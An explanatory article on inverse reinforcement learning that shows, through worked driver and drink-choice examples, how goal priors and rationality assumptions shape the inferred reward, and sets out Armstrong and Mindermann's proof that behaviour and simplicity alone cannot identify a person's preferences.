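# Restricting the possible goals or assuming rationality when inferring a person's reward function

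## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and the two assumptions it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world or to each action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the algorithm is given the behaviour and has to find the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first formalised the problem in machine learning. Biologists have since used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. A survey by Arora and Doshi (2021) gives the example of drivers joining a motorway, whose recorded trajectories could reveal how a typical driver weighs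 safety against speed.

Recordings of a person's behaviour are not enough to identify their reward function. A driver who squeezes into a small gap may care little about safety, or may care a great deal and have misjudged the gap. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore needs two assumptions. The first is about which reward functions the person might have (the candidate set) and how probable each one is before anyone looks at the behaviour (the goal prior). The second is about the planner, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases and errors. Most methods assume that the planner comes close to maximising the reward (the near-optimality assumption).

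### States, actions and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a driver leaves work and reaches a junction where she can turn onto the motorway or a back road. The state is her position and anything else that affects what happens next, and her actions are the two turnings. Transition probabilities are the chances that an action leads to each possible next state. On four evenings in five the motorway is clear and she gets home in 20 minutes, but on the fifth she meets a jam and needs 50. The back road always takes 30. The last two parts of the process are a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the later they come. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action.

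The value Q(s,a) is the total reward the driver can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) × [ R(s,a,s′) + γ × max Q(s′,a′) ]

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If the driver cares only about time, with a reward of −1 per minute and no discounting, the motorway is worth −(0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50) = −26 and the back road is worth −30, so her optimal policy is to take the motorway.

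### The Bayesian formula

An observer who knows the roads and sees the driver's turnings, but not her reward function, can apply Bayes' theorem. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this form of IRL:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(data | R)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of each candidate reward once the behaviour has come in. For the factor on the far right they used a noisily rational planner, which most of the later literature calls Boltzmann-rational:

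P(a | s,R) = exp(β × Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s,a′))

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0, the driver who cares only about time picks a turning at random. She takes the motorway on 60% of evenings at β = 0.1 and on 88% at β = 0.5. To combine several observations, the observer multiplies the probabilities of each choice. This is valid only if the person's policy stays the same throughout, which Ramachandran and Amir make a condition.

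The observer now considers two candidate reward functions. In the first, the driver cares only about time. In the second, she also enjoys the scenery on the back road enough to make up for ten minutes of driving, which raises that road's value from −30 to −20. The observer gives the first candidate a prior probability of 80% and the second 20%, and sets β at 0.5. One evening the driver takes the back road. She would do so with probability 0.12 if she cared only about time, and with probability 0.95 if she also liked the scenery. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 0.10 and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the posterior probability that she likes the scenery is about two thirds.

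The candidate set and the goal prior determine P(R). If the driver takes the back road to visit her mother, that reward had a prior of zero, and observing more evenings cannot raise its probability. The assumed planner determines P(data | R). The figures 0.12 and 0.95 both assume that β = 0.5 and that she knows how often the motorway jams. If she overestimates the jams, an observer who leaves this error out of her planner will mistake it for a taste for scenery. In both cases the model is misspecified, meaning that the true reward or the true planner lies outside what the inference allows.

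Computing the posterior takes a lot of computation because every candidate reward needs its own Q values. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) reduce this computation by sampling Q values and calculating the rewards from them, which is much easier than the reverse. Their method still starts from a prior over rewards and assumes a noisily rational planner.

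### How researchers narrow the goals

The crudest way to restrict the possible goals is to list them, such as the handful of addresses a driver might be heading for. Researchers more often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features they have chosen, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) might record minutes, tolls and scenery, and only the weights w are unknown. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes several early methods that use this form, all with features selected by hand. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) points out that this form does not limit which rewards can be expressed, since the features can be any non-linear function of the state. Once the features are fixed, however, anything the researcher left out cannot be inferred as a goal.

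Other restrictions come from the shape of the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior for an observer who knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace prior where most states probably have negligible reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the scale for tasks with a few valuable goal states among many worthless ones. For an adventure game, they built a prior in which similar states tend to have related rewards, because a locked door stops mattering once the player has the treasure. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replace the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a prior over whole functions that gives similar rewards to states with similar features.

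Many methods also make the reward depend only on the state, not the action. Ramachandran and Amir do this to avoid overfitting because, they argue, IRL problems usually contain little information about the value of actions. Under that restriction, the reward can represent a driver's wish to be home, but it can represent a dislike of overtaking itself only if the state records that she has just overtaken.

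A method can contain an implicit prior over goals. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given a complete and optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, so it favours rewards that are close to zero in most states.

### The usual planners

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. On that assumption, one evening on the back road rules out the possibility that the driver cares only about time. The noisily rational model allows for some worse choices, so one evening is not conclusive. Researchers have interpreted its parameter β in more than one way. For Ramachandran and Amir, it measures the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same formula by assuming that the person's choices are, on average, within some margin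 of the best option, where a wider margin means a lower β.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were modelling real driving data, which is noisy, and wanted to infer route preferences and destinations from it. In their model the probability of a whole trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward. A later version, causal entropy maximisation, describes a person who maximises

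E [ Σ γᵗ × ( R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) + α × H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

Here H is the entropy of the person's policy π in each state, which measures how random the choice is, and α sets how much weight that randomness gets. The probability of an action again grows exponentially with its score, but the score is calculated differently. The Boltzmann-rational planner scores the current action as if every later action will be perfect, while the causal-entropy planner allows for randomness in later actions too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A traveller who sometimes misses connections has reason to prefer the direct train, and the causal-entropy model roughly captures that reasoning.

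Skalse and Abate call these three planners the standard ones, but they think all three are wrong about people, whose behaviour is too complicated for any simple rule. Inference can still work when the planner is wrong in detail. Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on two simulated agents that were not noisily rational in their sense. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, the method still came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. However, both agents were nearly optimal by design, so the test covers small lapses but not systematic bias.

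### Three kinds of ambiguity

A reward function is identifiable if, given the assumptions, the data could determine it up to changes that do not matter. IRL fails to meet this standard in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

Some differences between reward functions don't matter because they leave the optimal policy unchanged. One is doubling every reward, which doubles every Q value. Another is adding the same constant to every reward in a process that never ends. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1, a kind of normalisation that economists also use. If the planner is noisily rational, however, doubling the rewards makes the person look more decisive unless β is also halved. So if β is unknown, the behaviour determines only the product of β and the scale of the reward.

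Some rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. A driver who takes the motorway every evening may want to be home soon or may like driving fast, and her choice of route during roadworks with a low speed limit would show which. The mathematical version of this ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds to the reward for each action the discounted expected value of some function φ of the next state and subtracts φ of the present state. What is added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so the person's behaviour does not change. But the expected value of φ at the next state depends on the transition probabilities, so a correction that cancels exactly in one environment generally fails to cancel in another. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal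 behaviour does not determine the reward. They show that, for entropy-maximising planners, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine it up to a constant. Without such data, Skalse and Abate find, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but there is no guarantee that it will be right for a new one.

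If the planner is unknown, observing a person in new environments does not remove the ambiguity about their reward. A person who maximises a reward R and a person who minimises −R make the same choices on every possible road network. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations does not remove the ambiguity either. Removing it requires an assumption about the planner, or evidence about the planner from a source other than the behaviour.

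### What depends on the assumptions when a machine acts on the result

If an engineer only wants a machine to copy a skill, a wrong reward is good enough if it produces the right movements. Skalse and Abate contrast this with using IRL to learn what a person prefers, where the inferred reward has to match the person's real aims. An AI system acting for someone will meet situations that the person never demonstrated, and there it has only the inferred reward to guide it.

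Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Anyone deploying it would first want a high-confidence limit on how far its policy falls short of the best policy under the demonstrator's true reward. Their method computes this limit from samples of the posterior, assuming a uniform prior over goals and a noisily rational planner. If either assumption is badly wrong, the limit may be wrong too, even though it will look just as precise.

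The same formula also covers evidence other than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options. When a person compares two of a robot's trajectories, the options are the two trajectories. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, also uses such comparisons as data. When a person switches a robot off, the options are switching it off and doing nothing, and the robot should infer that what it was about to do had a low reward. The strength of this inference depends on β. As β grows without limit, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative, and a single accidental press of the switch could then permanently exclude the person's true reward.

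### A method from 2025 that still has to choose both

Recent methods loosen these assumptions but still need them. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies agents whose reward is their own intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in their group. The altruism level λ is zero for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one. The method observes the same agents in several groups, using changes of partners in place of changes of environment. In random three-player games with 512 states, the best version of the method had an altruism error of 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with one, on a scale where 1 is the expected error of guessing.

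They say that version doesn't need to assume the agents are rational, but it still assumes to some degree that they are near-optimal. It first infers the agents' policies from the data, then gives each candidate reward a weight of exp(−c × Δ), where Δ is the policy's distance from a noisily rational response to the other players. The constant c expresses how strictly the observer believes the agents to be near-optimal.

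The goals need priors as well. Villin and Dimitrakakis put a Gaussian prior on the intrinsic rewards and a uniform prior from −5 to 5 on altruism. For β they use an exponential prior with parameter 10. If 10 is the rate, the prior mean of β is 0.1, the same value they report for the agents in the random games.

They then varied these choices in games with 343 states. Changing the prior on β from uniform to sharply peaked made little difference to the estimates of intrinsic reward. This suggests that the method tolerates wrong assumptions about the amount of noise, but it doesn't test wrong assumptions about the kind of noise, because the demonstrators were all simulated agents whose behaviour really was noisily rational. The prior on rewards mattered far more. Both a very tight and a very loose Gaussian made the estimates worse, and with a nearly uniform prior the inferred intrinsic rewards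 were no better than random guesses. Even a nearly uniform prior favours some rewards over others, because the Gaussian applies to a parameter that the method squeezes into the range from 0 to 1 to obtain the reward. A prior that is almost flat over the parameter therefore makes most rewards likely to be near 0 or 1.

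## Three drink choices: a worked comparison of the two assumptions

A host offers a guest tea, coffee or juice on three occasions. The guest takes tea twice, then coffee. The host wants to infer which drinks the guest likes, using Bayes' theorem and the noisily rational planner from the previous section. Each choice has no consequences beyond the drink itself, so the Q value of each drink is its reward. The reward is 1 for a drink the guest likes and 0 for any other.

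The example is invented, so it shows what can happen to an inference, not how often it happens. However, a reader can check every figure on a calculator. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in realistic problems, researchers can calculate the posterior exactly only in a few special cases and otherwise have to approximate it.

The noisily rational choice rule has a long record in economics of predicting what people buy. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) borrowed it in *The Child as Econometrician* to model how young children work out what others like. *Social cognition*, a textbook chapter, applies it to choices of fruit.

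### Three candidates

Suppose the host considers three reward functions, "tea only", "coffee only" and "juice only", and gives each a prior of one third. A guest who likes only tea takes tea with probability e^β / (e^β + 2) and each of the other drinks with probability 1 / (e^β + 2). At β = 1 these are 0.576 and 0.212. The probability of tea, tea, coffee under each candidate is then:

- tea only: 0.576 × 0.576 × 0.212 = 0.070
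- coffee only: 0.212 × 0.212 × 0.576 = 0.026
- juice only: 0.212 × 0.212 × 0.212 = 0.010

The priors are equal, so the host only has to divide each figure by the total. The posterior probabilities are 0.67 for "tea only", 0.24 for "coffee only" and 0.09 for "juice only". At β = 3, the guest takes a liked drink with probability 0.909 and each of the others with probability 0.045, and the same calculation gives "tea only" a posterior probability of 0.95.

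A shorter way to get these results is to count how often the guest takes the drink that each candidate favours, since each time multiplies that candidate's score by e^β. This happens twice for "tea only" and once for "coffee only", so the odds are e^β to 1 in favour of "tea only", which is 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 20 to 1 at β = 3. At β = 0 the odds are even and the host has learned nothing. The rationality parameter β therefore sets how strongly a given piece of evidence counts. Researchers often choose it with little thought. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that many earlier methods leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

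The host becomes more confident in "tea only" as β rises from 1 to 3, even though that candidate fits the choices less well. The probability of the three choices under "tea only" falls from 0.070 to 0.037, but its posterior rises because the probabilities under the other two candidates fall proportionally more. A posterior ranks the candidates against one another, so one of them can score 0.95 while explaining the behaviour badly. If the host assumed perfect rationality and treated each choice as a hard constraint, as Jeon and colleagues describe, no candidate would remain, since nobody who likes only one drink would choose both tea and coffee.

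### A fourth candidate

The host now adds the candidate "tea and coffee equally", which gives both drinks a reward of 1, and lowers each candidate's prior to one quarter. Under the new candidate, the guest takes tea with probability e^β / (2e^β + 1) and coffee with the same probability. This probability is 0.422 at β = 1 and 0.488 at β = 3, so the three choices together have probability 0.075 and 0.116 respectively.

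At β = 1, "tea only" gets 0.39 and the new candidate, "tea and coffee equally", gets 0.42. "Tea only" rises slightly to 0.40 at around β = 1.4 and falls after that. At β = 3, it gets 0.24 and the new candidate gets 0.75. At β = 5, "tea only" gets 0.05, compared with 0.99 in the set of three.

The single cup of coffee explains why the same increase in assumed rationality favours "tea only" in one candidate set and counts against it in the other. A guest who likes only tea takes coffee about one time in five at β = 1, but only about one time in 22 at β = 3. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the set of three, every candidate has to treat at least one choice as a mistake, and "tea only" needs the fewest mistakes. The other set includes "tea and coffee equally",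 which needs none. Raising β makes mistakes less probable under every candidate, but the candidate set determines which choices count as mistakes and therefore which rewards the evidence can support.

Adding a candidate does not always hurt the ones already there. If the guest had taken tea three times, "tea only" would get a probability of 0.87 in the set of four at β = 3, and "tea and coffee equally" would get 0.13. The second candidate divides its probability between two drinks, so it gives three teas a lower probability. Lucas and colleagues use the same effect, known as the Bayesian Occam's razor, to explain why a small child may at first assume that everyone shares the same tastes. A hypothesis that can fit many patterns of choice gives less probability to each, and it becomes more probable than a simpler one only after the simpler one has made enough wrong predictions.

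### What else the host has fixed

Behaviour reveals only β multiplied by the scale of the rewards, so a value of β has no meaning until the host fixes that scale. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies this problem in the paired comparisons that developers use to train language models. A near-even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that hurried judges miss. Xing proves that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, however many the observer collects. The host avoids the problem only by assuming that a liked drink is worth exactly 1.

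That stipulation is open to question, because "tea and coffee equally" assigns twice as much total reward as "tea only". *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) requires every candidate's weight vector to have the same length, so that values of β are comparable between goals. Under this rule, tea and coffee would be worth 0.71 each. "Tea only" would then lead at β = 1, with a probability of 0.41 against 0.38 for "tea and coffee equally", but would still fall to 0.26 at β = 3. The reversal between the two candidate sets still occurs on this scale, although the most probable goal at β = 1 changes.

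The host could also infer β together with the goal, as Bobu and colleagues do. They treat a low β as a warning that the goal may be missing from the candidate set. If the host starts out thinking β = 1 and β = 3 equally likely, the three drinks reduce the probability of β = 3 to 0.27 with the set of three goals, but only to 0.46 with the set of four. The guest looks less rational to a host who has not thought of "tea and coffee equally". But three choices are far too few for a reliable warning, and a careless guest who really did like only tea could produce the same figures.

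β can also vary between choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected each human judgement, and they lower β where bias seems likely. Suppose the host believes that the guest was distracted on the third occasion, and sets β to 0 for the coffee while leaving it at 3 for the teas. In the set of four, the probability of "tea only" rises from 0.24 to 0.77. This helps if the coffee was an accident, but if the guest likes coffee, the host has discarded the only evidence of it.

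People also have to make some such assumption when they infer each other's preferences. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) found that participants in one experiment did not expect others to be perfect maximisers. People may still overestimate how rational others are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.48 between people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems and the rule of always taking the higher expected value. Yet psychologists find that people interpret one another's choices as largely rational, and the inferences of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, correlated at 0.97 with those of people. A host who did the same would use too high a β, and could then place too much or too little confidence in "tea only", depending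 on which other goals the host had in mind.

### The drinks on offer

The drinks the guest could have taken and the goals the host considers are separate lists, and the host can get either one wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn of this when the options are implicit, such as when a person demonstrates a task and the observer has to imagine what else the person might have done.

Suppose the juice had run out before the guest arrived. A guest who likes only juice would then have no reason to prefer tea to coffee and would take each with probability one half. The three choices therefore have a probability of 0.125 under "juice only", compared with 0.043 under "tea only" at β = 3. With the original three candidates, "juice only" now has a posterior probability of 0.73. A host who wrongly believed that juice was available would have given "juice only" a posterior probability of 0.002.

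Even young children seem to take the options into account. Lucas and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. The children then had two chances, with different toys, to pick what the puppet liked. On average, they picked 0.96 times out of two the toy it had taken when the box held nothing else, and 1.67 times when only 18% of the toys in the box were of that kind. The puppet behaved identically in both cases, but the children drew a stronger conclusion when it had passed over more alternatives.

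### A guest who may be minimising

In the last version of the example, juice is available every time, β is 3 and the host considers only the original three goals. The host is now unsure whether the guest is a maximiser, as before, or a minimiser, who takes each drink with probability proportional to exp(−β × its reward). A guest who politely leaves a favourite drink for others would behave like a minimiser. The host gives the two planners equal probability.

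A minimiser whose reward is "juice only" avoids juice and is indifferent between tea and coffee, so it chooses each of those two with probability 0.488. A maximiser who likes tea and coffee equally has the same choice probabilities. Written in the order tea, coffee, juice, the "juice only" reward is (0, 0, 1). Minimising it is the same as maximising (0, 0, −1), and adding 1 to every drink, which changes no choice, gives (1, 1, 0). The host has removed "tea and coffee equally" from the candidate set, but a minimiser with the "juice only" reward still produces the same behaviour.

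To score each goal, the host averages over the two planners:

- tea only: ½ × 0.0374 + ½ × 0.0003 = 0.019
- coffee only: ½ × 0.0019 + ½ × 0.0058 = 0.004
- juice only: ½ × 0.0001 + ½ × 0.1161 = 0.058

Dividing by the total gives "juice only" a posterior of 0.72, even though the guest never took juice. The table compares this result with the earlier ones. In every row, the three drinks were on offer and a liked drink is worth 1.

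| Candidates | Planner | β | Tea only | Coffee only | Juice only | Tea and coffee equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Maximiser | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | not considered |
| Three | Maximiser | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | not considered |
| Four | Maximiser | 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Four | Maximiser | 3 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| Three | Maximiser or minimiser | 1 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.39 | not considered |
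| Three | Maximiser or minimiser | 3 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.72 | not considered |
| Four | Maximiser or minimiser | 3 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Narrowing the set of possible goals does not replace an assumption about the planner. With only three possible goals, about as few as an inference could work with, the host still ends up favouring the drink that the guest always refused.

Few hosts would think a minimiser as likely as a maximiser, and the result depends heavily on that prior. If the minimiser has a prior of 10%, "juice only" has a probability of 0.25 and "tea only" has 0.71. The two goals become equally likely when the prior reaches about 24%. But the host has to get this prior from outside the inference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this point formally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The probability of a person's behaviour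 given a reward is a sum over possible planners, each weighted by its prior, and is undefined without those weights.

In the last row of the table, which includes all four goals and both planners, "juice only" and "tea and coffee equally" tie at 0.42. Watching the guest choose more drinks, however many, would not break the tie.

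## The 2018 proof that behaviour and simplicity do not fix the reward

The tie at the end of the drinks example is one case of a general problem. In a paper for the 2018 NeurIPS conference, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function can explain any behaviour if the observer assumes nothing about the planner. They also argued that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails. The proof about behaviour takes one line, while the argument about simplicity is longer and includes a step that they could only conjecture.

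### Planners and compatible pairs

The setting is a Markov decision process without its reward function. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy π assigns one action to each state. The planner p is a function from reward functions to policies, so a person with planner p and reward R follows the policy p(R).

The observer sees the policy π but not the planner p or the reward R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. The driver from the first section might take the back road every evening because she likes the scenery or because she overestimates the jams on the motorway. Both explanations are compatible with her policy, but a machine choosing her route should keep her on the back road in the first case and move her to the motorway in the second.

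Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer fully knows the environment and the person's policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. No real observer knows this much. The assumption makes the result stronger, because an observer who can already predict every action has nothing more to learn by watching.

### Any reward can explain any policy

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. In the driver's case, this planner is a habit so fixed that she would take the back road no matter what she wanted. If she works that way, her behaviour gives no information about her goals.

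A second part of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function, which is true by definition. The driver's behaviour therefore rules out only planners that would not send her down the back road under any reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial and compare the result to David Hume's argument that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is". The idea that the driver's whole life is one unbreakable habit fits all of her behaviour perfectly. Few people would believe it, but an observer who rejects it is relying on an assumption about people, not on the data.

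### What a wrong reward could cost

Suppose a machine has to act for the person without knowing her reward function. Its regret is the reward it loses by following policy m instead of the best policy for her:

Reg(m, R) = V\*(R) − V(m, R)

Here V(m, R) is the expected total reward from following m, and V\*(R) is the most that any policy could achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with an unreliable reward signal. For any policy m,

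max over R of Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ × max over m′ and R of Reg(m′, R)

In words, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

Comparing a reward function with its negative shows why. Let m′ and R′ be the policy and reward function with the largest regret, M. Under R′, the regret of the machine's policy m is V\*(R′) − V(m, R′). Under −R′, m′ beats m by V(m, R′) − V(m′, R′), so the machine's regret is at least that much. These two amounts add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

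For example, suppose a machine has to choose once between the motorway and the back road for the driver, and one road is worth 1 to her and the other −1. A machine that always picks the back road has a regret of 2, the largest possible, if she prefers the motorway. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever road she prefers, and no other method does better in the worst case.

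This is a bound on the worst case, so it doesn't show that machines acting on inferred rewards will usually do badly. The proof also requires both R′ and −R′ to be possible goals. An observer with good reason to exclude one of them may be able to guarantee a better worst case.

### Three degenerate explanations

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. In the matching prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability. One might hope that the true planner and reward function, with their general biases and stable wants, need only a short program, while an absurd planner needs a long one.

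However, three absurd pairs are very easy to program. The paper calls them degenerate:

- **The indifferent pair** combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero everywhere. The driver wants nothing and takes the back road anyway.
- **The greedy pair** uses a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever action π prescribes and 0 to every other action. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so it follows π exactly. The driver wants to do precisely what she does, and never makes a mistake.
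- **The anti-greedy pair** uses −R_π and a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The driver hates everything she does and always makes the worst choice.

A machine that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to help the driver. With the greedy pair, it would keep her on the back road even if she was wrong about the jams. With the anti-greedy pair, it would take her by any road except the one she chose.

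### Why a preference for simplicity does not remove them

The policy π can be computed from any compatible pair (p, R), because p(R) = π. A short instruction turns the shortest program for a compatible pair into a program for π, and a few more lines turn that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. For instance, the program for R_π runs π in the current state and returns 1 if the output matches the action in question and 0 otherwise. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair, where c is the length of the added code.

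Reversing a pair also adds almost no complexity. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, like the minimiser in the drinks example. If (p, R) is the true account of the driver, (−p, −R) fits equally well but gives her exactly the opposite goals. This reversed pair is harder to dismiss than the degenerate ones because it keeps every detail of her real biases. A programmer can describe a person as maximising rewards or as minimising penalties in about the same space. One description may be a few bits shorter, but which one depends on the programming language.

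All of this assumes a "reasonable" language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one in which the conversions above never add more than c bits, for some c that seems intuitively small. They concede that the results fail in some languages. For example, a language could be designed so that the single digit 0 encodes the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. That language would not help anyone infer the reward, because its designer would already have to know the true pair. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

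Other measures of simplicity have a similar problem. Counting running time as well as length would penalise the greedy planner as it stands, because it runs π once for every available action. The indifferent pair is unaffected, because its planner ignores the reward and just runs π. For the greedy pair, Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the reward function's source code. A planner that recognises the code for R_π can run π once and copy its output, so the pair takes barely longer to run than π alone.

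They also reject limits on the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone, because each degenerate pair has either a trivially simple planner or a trivially simple reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to have similar complexity would exclude all three pairs. But an observer could start with the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the rest, then adjust the split until the complexities matched.

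### Which restrictions exclude which pair

Researchers already use restrictions that exclude these pairs, though no single restriction excludes all of them.

Banning the zero reward removes the indifferent pair as defined, but the indifferent planner can be paired with any other reward and produce the same behaviour. The driver could want to live by the sea and take the back road regardless, and describing the sea adds only a few bits. To exclude all such pairs, the observer has to assume that she would behave differently if she wanted something else. Assuming near-optimality excludes the pairs with rewards such as living by the sea, but not the one with the zero reward, since any behaviour is optimal for someone who wants nothing. Assuming noisy rationality with a known β also helps rule out the zero reward, because a noisily rational person who wants nothing would choose at random.

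The greedy pair passes every test of rationality because the driver gets the maximum reward at every step. The near-optimality assumption therefore favours this explanation over any in which she makes mistakes. Excluding it requires a restriction on goals. If the reward may depend only on the state, R_π is excluded, because it gives different numbers to two actions in the same state. But if the state records her last turning, a reward for having just taken the turning that π prescribes produces the same behaviour in a planner that looks one step ahead.

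Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want excludes the anti-greedy pair. If the assumption is true of the driver, it also excludes the reversed copy of the true pair. Restricting the possible goals is a poor substitute, because even if the observer removes the opposite of every goal on the list, a minimiser with some other goal may still fit the behaviour, as happened with the guest who never took juice.

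### Whether the true pair could still be the simplest

The results so far show that the degenerate pairs come within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, but the true pair could still be simpler than they are. A small difference in bits has a large effect on the prior. If the true pair were 20 bits shorter than the greedy pair, the simplicity prior would favour it by about a million to one. To conclude that an observer who relies on simplicity would choose a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that a reasonable account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments for this claim but call it a conjecture.

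Human biases involve a great deal of detail. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person has to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary with culture, personality and even the order of the questions, so choosing one account of rationality takes information that the policy does not contain. The paper adds that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating wants from mistakes without finding one.

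A defender of Occam's razor can accept that the true pair is complex and still reject the conclusion. Human behaviour is complex too, and the true pair might be the shortest program that generates it. The greedy pair would then be slightly longer, because it would have to contain the true pair to compute π. The long search for a method does not show that simplicity fails here, because physicists have also failed so far to find a complete theory, and few people take this as evidence that simplicity is a bad guide to physics.

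The defender can also object that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions. One could instead propose empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. By the same reasoning as before, this degenerate theory is only slightly longer than the simplest correct one. If such theories don't threaten physics, it is unclear why they should threaten attempts to infer preferences.

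One answer is that the two tasks have different aims. Any theory that generates the right history is good enough for prediction, however it divides laws from conditions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", people attribute beliefs and desires to something in order to predict it. The paper instead describes attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them, and better predictions do not guarantee success at that. This answer is incomplete, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and the degenerate theory is useless for that. But physicists can set up different initial conditions and watch the same laws at work, whereas an observer of the driver sees her planner working on only one reward function and never sees that function directly.

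The claim about complexity has a more technical defence. The true pair determines both the person's policy and how far each action falls short of the best one. Any program for the true pair must therefore be about as long as the shortest program for the policy and these shortfalls together. In the degenerate pairs the shortfall is the same in every state, so it adds almost nothing to the length. One version of the paper makes this a theorem by assuming that the shortfalls remain complex even for someone who knows the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge there that a simple route from the policy to the shortfalls would undermine the theorem. Such a route exists if the true pair is the shortest program for the policy, because finding that program would reveal the shortfalls with little added complexity. The theorem therefore assumes the point in dispute, and neither side has proved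 its case. The result about the reversed pair does not depend on this dispute.

### Christiano's argument about accurate models

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, reaches a similar conclusion without measuring complexity. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open even with complete data on the person's behaviour.

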